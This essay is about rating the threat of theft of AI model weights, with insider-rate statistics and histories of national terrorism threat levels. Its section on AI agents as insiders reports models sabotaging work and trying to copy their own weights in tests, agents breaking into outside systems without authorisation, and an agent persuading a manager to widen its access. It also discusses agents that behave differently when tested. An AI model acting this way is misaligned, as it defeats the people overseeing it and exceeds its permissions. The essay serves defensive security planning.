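A developer has too little reason to pay the full cost of this security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose stronger defences cost $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by a state from 10 to 4 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the defences save it $60 million a year on average, less than they cost. If the total harm to society is $10 billion, they save society $600 million a year on average. These figures are illustrative, but the developer gains less than society does whenever other people bear most of the loss.

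Under the nuclear rule, plant owners pay to defeat the design basis threat, and the government deals with enemy states. AI developers and governments could divide the cost of defense the same way, but the comparison is imperfect because an army can respond to an open attack on a reactor but can't intercept a bribe inside a private company. If the developer excludes foreign intelligence services from the attackers it plans for, and the government does nothing inside the company, nobody is defending the weights against those services.

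It would be better for the developer to pay for its buildings, guards and systems, and for the government to supply what a company can't buy, such as checks against intelligence files and warnings about specific operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also calls for financial support from the US government. Taxpayers might fairly object, since the same essay cites valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic in early 2026. Public money is easier to justify for shared research into secure hardware than for one company's physical security.

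A legal minimum for all frontier developers would address much of the concern about rivals, since none of them could save money by skipping the defences. It wouldn't apply to developers in other countries, and it would give the government more influence over the companies. That may worry employees and customers who consider their own government a possible threat.

### A written threat for the invented developer

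The developer can combine the two US methods by listing the attackers it must stop, as the NRC does, and recording each of the others as an accepted risk with an owner and a review date. The entries below are illustrative.

| Attacker | Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the fifty, acting alone | Must stop | Head of information security |
| Up to five intruders with power tools, a stolen pass and one inside helper | Must stop | Head of physical security |
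| A foreign service that recruits two of the fifty | Accept until stronger controls are ready; review every six months | Chief executive, with the board's approval |
| Seizure of the building by armed forces | Leave to the government | Chief executive, after confirming which agency would respond |

The third row should include a probability. Under the earlier assumptions, a service that targets the developer has about a 9 per cent chance of recruiting at least two of the fifty. A board that approves the policy with that figure in front of it knows what risk it is accepting, which it may not if the policy only says that "sophisticated insiders" are excluded.

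The developer could publish the kinds of attacker and keep the numbers confidential, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. An outside auditor would need to see both, because a company that chooses which attackers it must defend against can always pass by choosing weaker ones.

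## Revising the rating as evidence arrives

The invented developer's rating is dated 15 December 2026 and covers the following year. In that time staff will join and leave, a red team may test the exit searches, and a rival may announce a theft. The planner needs a rule for how far each event should move the estimate, because without one the most recent or dramatic event will probably move it too far.

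### Updating the insider rate

A simple rule treats the starting estimate as if it were past data. For insiders, the developer started from one attempted theft per 10,000 person-years. Suppose the planner trusts this figure as much as a record of 0.5 cases in 5,000 person-years, which is the same rate. New evidence then adds to both numbers:

revised rate = (0.5 + new cases) ÷ (5,000 + new person-years)

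The starting belief uses half a case, which nobody could observe, because a small number is a convenient way to express weak knowledge. Statisticians call this belief a gamma prior. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between about 1 in 2.5 million and 1 in 2,600, a range that includes the rates for all four populations in the base-rate comparison.

Fifty people working for four years add 200 person-years. The table shows what different records over that time would do to the estimate.

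| Record over 200 person-years | Calculation | Rate per 10,000 person-years | Yearly chance among fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing counted yet | 0.5 ÷ 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| No known theft | 0.5 ÷ 5,200 | 0.96 | 0.48% |
| No known theft, if half of all thefts go unseen | 0.5 ÷ 5,100 | 0.98 | 0.49% |
| One confirmed theft | 1.5 ÷ 5,200 | 2.9 | 1.4% |

Four years without a detected theft barely change the estimate because the planner expected none. If half of all thefts go unseen, those years count as only 100 fully observed person-years and change the estimate even less. Halving it would take 5,000 person-years without a detected theft, or a century with the same fifty people. Martin and Mercer (2025) warn in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide it.

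A confirmed theft is unlikely at the starting rate, so it nearly triples the estimate. It would then take almost 200 more years without one to bring the rate back to 1 in 10,000.

These results depend heavily on the weight of the prior. One theft would raise the rate to only 1.2 in 10,000 if the planner had treated the same starting rate as worth 5 cases in 50,000 person-years, but to 15 in 10,000 if the planner had treated it as worth 0.05 cases in 500. The known cases are too few to show which weight is right, so the planner should choose one and record it before any new evidence arrives. The prior used here also gives less than a 0.2 per cent chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, so a planner who takes that more cautious figure seriously needs a wider prior.

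The rule assumes that thefts are independent, so if the confirmed thief worked for a foreign service, 2.9 in 10,000 is too low for the other 49.

### A theft at another company

A theft at a rival is also evidence, but the planner should discount it because the rival's staff, secrets and defences are different. Suppose the rival has had 200 people with access for four years, or 800 person-years, and confirms one theft. Counting the rival's record at half weight adds 0.5 cases and 400 person-years to the developer's own record. The estimate becomes 1.0 ÷ 5,600, or about 1.8 cases per 10,000 person-years.

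That figure is too high if the planner looks at other companies only when one of them announces a theft. Suppose nine more rivals of the same size announced none. Including them at half weight lowers the estimate to 1.1 in 10,000. If thefts at all ten rivals had a 50% chance of becoming public, the estimate would be about 1.4 in 10,000.

The planner also has to avoid counting a case twice. The cases of Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li helped set the starting rate, so the planner can't also use them to raise it.

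### Evidence that a service has chosen the developer

Some evidence concerns whether an intelligence service is targeting the developer. In the earlier example, there was a 10 per cent chance of this, and a targeted developer had a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the fifty would give in. Suppose a government agency warns the developer, and such a warning is ten times as likely if the developer is a target. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9, so the probability of being targeted rises to 53 per cent. The chance that at least one of the fifty attempts a theft rises from about 4 to 21 per cent. The factor of ten is illustrative, but a credible warning can change the estimate more than a confirmed theft does.

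A second warning counts in full only if it has a separate source. If two agencies repeat the same informant's claim and the planner multiplies the odds by ten for each warning, the probability comes out at 92 per cent when it should still be 53.

A lack of visible activity after a warning is also weak evidence that there is no operation. If the developer would notice signs of a real operation in one year out of five, a year without signs lowers the probability only from 53 to 47 per cent. A larger reduction may be justified, since the service might lose interest, but the lack of visible activity can't establish that it has.

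### What should trigger a review

If the developer reviewed its rating only once a year, it could spend months relying on a figure it already had reason to change. It should review the rating whenever any of the following events occurs.

| Event | What it changes | Illustrative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft by an employee | Rate of insider attempts | Yearly chance of an attempt among fifty rises from 0.5 to 1.4% |
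| Near miss, such as a guard finding a hidden drive | Rate of attempts, and the record of the defence | Yearly chance of an insider theft rises from 0.15 to 0.39% |
| Failed red-team test | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Insider success rises from 30 to 40% |
| Intelligence warning | Chance that a service is targeting the developer | Rises from 10 to 53% |
| Access for 30 more people | Number of possible insiders | Yearly chance of an attempt rises from 0.5 to 0.8% |
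| Second site, as exposed as the first | Number of places to attack | Yearly chance of theft by intruders rises from 0.27 to 0.54% |
| More capable model | Attackers' motive | No data, so the planner reconsiders every attempt rate |

Managers who record a near miss only as a success for security can revise the rating in the wrong direction. Suppose the exit search missed three of ten hidden drives in earlier trials, and a guard conducting the search then catches a real thief. The search has now found eight drives out of eleven, so the estimated chance of getting past it falls from 30 to 27 per cent. But the developer has also learned that an insider tried to steal the weights, which almost triples its estimate of how often insiders attempt theft. The estimated chance of a successful insider theft therefore more than doubles, even though the search worked.

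A red-team test, in which staff or contractors play the attacker, provides evidence about the defences but not about how common real thieves are. If the team hides ten more drives and gets five of them out, the search has missed eight of 20 in total, or 40 per cent. The estimated yearly chance of an insider theft then rises from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent.

Other changes don't produce an event that the developer would notice. A foreign service may hire more officers, or a method of attack may become cheaper. The developer therefore also needs scheduled reviews, perhaps every three months.

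### Why a more capable model is a bigger target

As a rough approximation, an attacker who weighs costs will try to steal the weights if

chance of success × value of the weights > cost of the attempt

Suppose an operation costs $10 million, the top of RAND's budget range for OC4, and has a 10 per cent chance of success. It is worthwhile only if the attacker values the weights at more than $100 million. If the developer replaces a model worth $50 million to the attacker with one worth $500 million, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the guards, locks and staff are the same. To make it unprofitable again through defence alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of success from 10 per cent to below 2 per cent.

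The developer should review its rating before it starts training a more capable model, because the first useful checkpoints exist long before release and the countermeasures stay the same until somebody improves them.

Governments don't value a model only in money, so this inequality predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It also applies when a model loses value. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the old weights are worth little to a thief, so the developer can lower their rating and move its best protection to newer weights.

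### The UK's terrorism threat levels

The UK has published a terrorism threat rating since 2006. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) chooses one of five levels: low, moderate, substantial, severe or critical. According to *Threat Levels*, published by the domestic security service MI5, substantial means that an attack is likely, and severe means that one is highly likely. The analysts consider terrorists' capability and intentions, the available intelligence, and how soon an attack might come. They rarely have specific, reliable information about a plot, so they mostly use fragments of information and comparisons with past attacks.

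On 30 April 2026, the day after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London, JTAC completed a review and raised the UK's national threat level from substantial to severe. *UK National Threat Level* (2026), a letter to the chair of Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, describes the assessment as independent. The Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) adds that the threat from individuals and small groups had been rising for some time, so the stabbing wasn't the only reason for the increase.

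A five-level scale can't show a gradual rise until the estimate crosses a boundary between levels. Outsiders can't tell whether the stabbing pushed the estimate over that boundary or prompted analysts to make a change that was already due. A developer that records a probability alongside the level avoids this uncertainty, because it can raise the estimate from 0.42 to 0.6 per cent without waiting for an incident.

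The Home Office also gives the new rating a time frame, defining "severe" as meaning that an attack is highly likely within six months. This makes the forecast easier to check than one about the "near future", although "highly likely" still has no numerical probability.

JTAC's levels have no expiry date, but JTAC reviews them regularly and has lowered them. It raised the level to severe in November 2020 and again in November 2021, and lowered it to substantial about three months later each time. It then left the level unchanged for more than four years. It raised the level again in 2026, and a banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026) still showed severe on 22 September.

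According to Channel 103, a radio station in Jersey, the national level has mostly been severe since 2006 and has never fallen below substantial, so the public has never seen the bottom two levels in use. That may reflect the real danger, but it leaves fewer levels to distinguish one year from another.

### A rating that stayed high

The US had more trouble lowering its rating. In March 2002 it introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert with five levels, from green (low) to red (severe). Shapiro and Cohen, in *Color Bind* (2007), found that by mid-2007 the national level had risen to orange eight times and never fallen below yellow. Breaking up a terrorist cell was never the reason an orange alert ended.

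The level then almost stopped changing. According to Associated Press (2009), the government had last changed it in 2006, after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines in November 2010.

One reason was that the presidential directive behind the system never defined what made a risk "high". Shapiro and Cohen contrast this with a government plan from January 2001 that described the intelligence that would trigger each level. Without such criteria, nobody could show that the conditions for an orange alert had ended. The designers had also expected agencies to decide within a year what they would do at each level, but the agencies never did.

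The alerts gave recipients too little information to act on. An alert in May 2003 named power plants, dams, government buildings, petrol stations, trains, bridges and financial institutions as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60 to 80 per cent of state and local organisations wanted more specific information about the type, place or time of an attack. By August 2004, 38 per cent of likely voters believed the government might be using alerts for political reasons.

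A 2009 review looked for ways to bring the alert level down. Its co-chair Fran Townsend said members felt that the level "goes up, but it doesn't necessarily have a system for going down" (Homeland Security Advisory Council, *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009). The other co-chair, William Webster, wanted the burden of proof to fall on anyone who wished to keep it raised. Security Debrief, a security blog, reports a more specific proposal, under which the alert would return to a lower baseline within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified extending it.

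The US government replaced its colour-coded terrorism alerts on 26 April 2011. *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (White House, 2011) describes alerts about specific, credible threats, each with advice on what to do and an end date. Officials can extend an alert if they receive new information or the threat changes significantly, according to *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* (City of Miramar).

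An expiry date works better for emergency measures than for the estimate. For the invented developer, 15 quiet days after a warning would lower the chance that a service is targeting it by only one point, from 53 to 52 per cent. It might be reasonable to cancel the extra guards then because of their cost, but not to restore the old 10 per cent estimate. The developer could let the extra measures expire unless a manager renews them, and lower the estimate only when the evidence supports it.

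### Ratings that rose too slowly

The attacks of September 2001 made existing threat assessments for US nuclear sites look out of date. The NRC ordered temporary extra security at commercial plants in February 2002 but did not revise the plants' design basis threat until April 2003. Plants had until late October 2004 to comply, more than three years after the attacks.

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons sites, issued its own revised threat estimate in May 2003. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office attributed the delay of almost two years to a late intelligence assessment, a slow internal review, and sharp debates over how strong future attackers would be and whether the department had the resources to defend against them. The debate about resources should have come after the estimate was finished, so that cost couldn't influence the estimate.

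The NRC's temporary orders are a better example for the invented developer to follow. After a serious warning, the developer could suspend all copying of the weights the same day and take several weeks to revise the rating.

Public officials have a strong incentive to keep a rating high, because they will take much of the blame if they lower it shortly before an attack, while other organisations pay for the extra precautions. An AI developer's managers probably have the opposite incentive, because a higher rating would require them to spend money and slow down researchers, and if a theft is never discovered, nobody learns that the rating was too low. Clean records add to the temptation to keep the rating low, because they feel more reassuring than the calculation shows they are.

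The person who sets the rating should therefore not control the security budget or be responsible for release dates. The developer should also write down in advance which events would raise or lower the rating and how it would respond to each. Shapiro and Cohen similarly recommend negotiating the measures for each alert level before an emergency.

### AI agents as insiders

The estimates so far cover only people. Developers now also give AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) access to internal code and computers. If an agent can reach the weights, the population being rated now includes agents. The rate of 1 in 10,000 came from human cases, so the planner can't use it to estimate what agents will do.

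Martin, a former head of the UK centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". An agent might have a hidden flaw when the company installs it, like a planted employee, or become harmful later because of new data or altered instructions. It might also accumulate access, as employees do when they change roles and keep their old permissions.

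*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum for the US government by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), calls the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They point out that most official insider programmes define an insider as a person or as personnel, so an agency could follow the rules without covering its AI systems. They recommend testing models in adversarial scenarios, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and monitoring.

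In laboratory tests, models have sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights, but Pistillo and colleagues caution that models won't necessarily behave this way in normal use. Planners can therefore use the comparison with employees to identify the kinds of harm an agent could do, but it doesn't show that agents attempt theft as often as employees do.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and a report by Anadolu Agency (July 2026). These incidents cannot be used to estimate how often weights are stolen, but they are a good reason to include agents in the threat estimate.

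Security specialists disagree about how well methods designed for human insiders apply to AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy between agents and human insiders "precise", because an agent with slightly wrong goals can look loyal, pass its checks and do valuable work. ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat* argues that traditional programmes assume a known human with observable habits, clear accountability and identifiable intentions, and that agents disrupt each of these assumptions.

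Some methods for managing human insiders seem to transfer to AI better than others. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the usual checks on a job applicant, such as identity documents and criminal records, don't apply directly to AI. The nearest equivalents are a model's test results and information about who trained it and on what data. Monitoring transfers more easily, because a company can log an AI agent's commands as it logs an engineer's.

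Two-person control works poorly if both approvers are copies of the same model. A human thief had an illustrative 5 per cent chance of persuading a colleague, but if one copy of a model decides to take the weights, a second copy with the same training and information may well approve the request. The second approver should therefore be a person, or at least a different model. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's work.

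Shared training also makes copies of a model more likely to attempt theft together. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting theft in a year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 9.5 per cent. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of one model have access, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a flaw makes all of them try. The average number of attempts is still 0.1 per year, but the chance of any attempt is only 0.01 per cent, and if it happens, the developer faces 1,000 at once. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, because they share training but receive different instructions.

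Agents are much easier to test than people. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without an attempted theft would support a rate below 1 in 10,000 per trial. The developer might run that many trials in days, while its fifty employees would need 600 years to provide as many observations. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

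The survey goes further and argues that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider. This follows from its definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly whenever someone evaluates them. Real agents with harmful goals might be less consistent, so testing can still catch some of them.

An AI agent can't physically carry out a drive, so an egress limit works better against an agent than against an engineer. The agent could still ask a person for help. Martin and Mercer describe an agent persuading a manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't otherwise finish its work. The planner should therefore give agents their own branch in the attack tree and include the chance that they recruit an employee.

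The rating also needs a definition of who counts as an insider. Martin and Mercer (2025) note in *I'm Sorry Dave* that the UK's National Protective Security Authority changed its definition in 2023. It used to cover people who exploited their access or intended to, but now covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. A company that switched from the old definition to the new one would report a huge increase in insiders even if its staff's behaviour had not changed.

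### What governments and companies can tell each other

Governments have evidence that developers can't collect. An intelligence service may know that a foreign state has told its officers to recruit AI engineers, or recognise a job applicant as a foreign agent. It can also link approaches to employees at several companies when each company knows of only one. But the companies know who has access to the weights and who has recently behaved unusually.

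In the UK, MI5 uses its intelligence to inform protective security advice, and the National Protective Security Authority is part of MI5, according to its *Threats and Advice*. In the US, officials can use the alert system introduced in 2011 to warn the affected part of the private sector directly. Companies can also contact the FBI, which investigates espionage. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, works with industry.

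Companies have also begun to share information with one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That July, the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing AI security information between companies and government.

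Sharing even a simple count of cases would improve the insider estimate. Suppose ten similar developers each had fifty people with access for four years, or 2,000 person-years in all. If they pooled their records at full weight and none had had a theft, the starting rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall to 0.71 in 10,000. If one had had a theft, the rate would rise to 2.1 in 10,000 for all of them. Without sharing, the developer that had the theft would use 2.9 in 10,000 and the other nine would still use 0.96, even though the theft was evidence about their risk too.

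Companies have reasons to keep such cases secret. Reporting one could reveal a weakness to competitors, and an employer that names the wrong suspect may face a lawsuit. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, and proposes giving most evidence about insider defences to regulators in confidence. A regulator with reports from every developer could publish a combined count without identifying any company.

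Secrecy also limits what governments pass on. If nobody at the developer has a security clearance, an agency may be able to say only that the threat has increased. The planner then can't judge how reliable the source is or whether an earlier warning came from the same one. To be useful, a warning should at least describe the kind of attacker, the people or systems at risk, when an attack is likely and what the developer can do. An agency can often provide this without revealing how it got the information.
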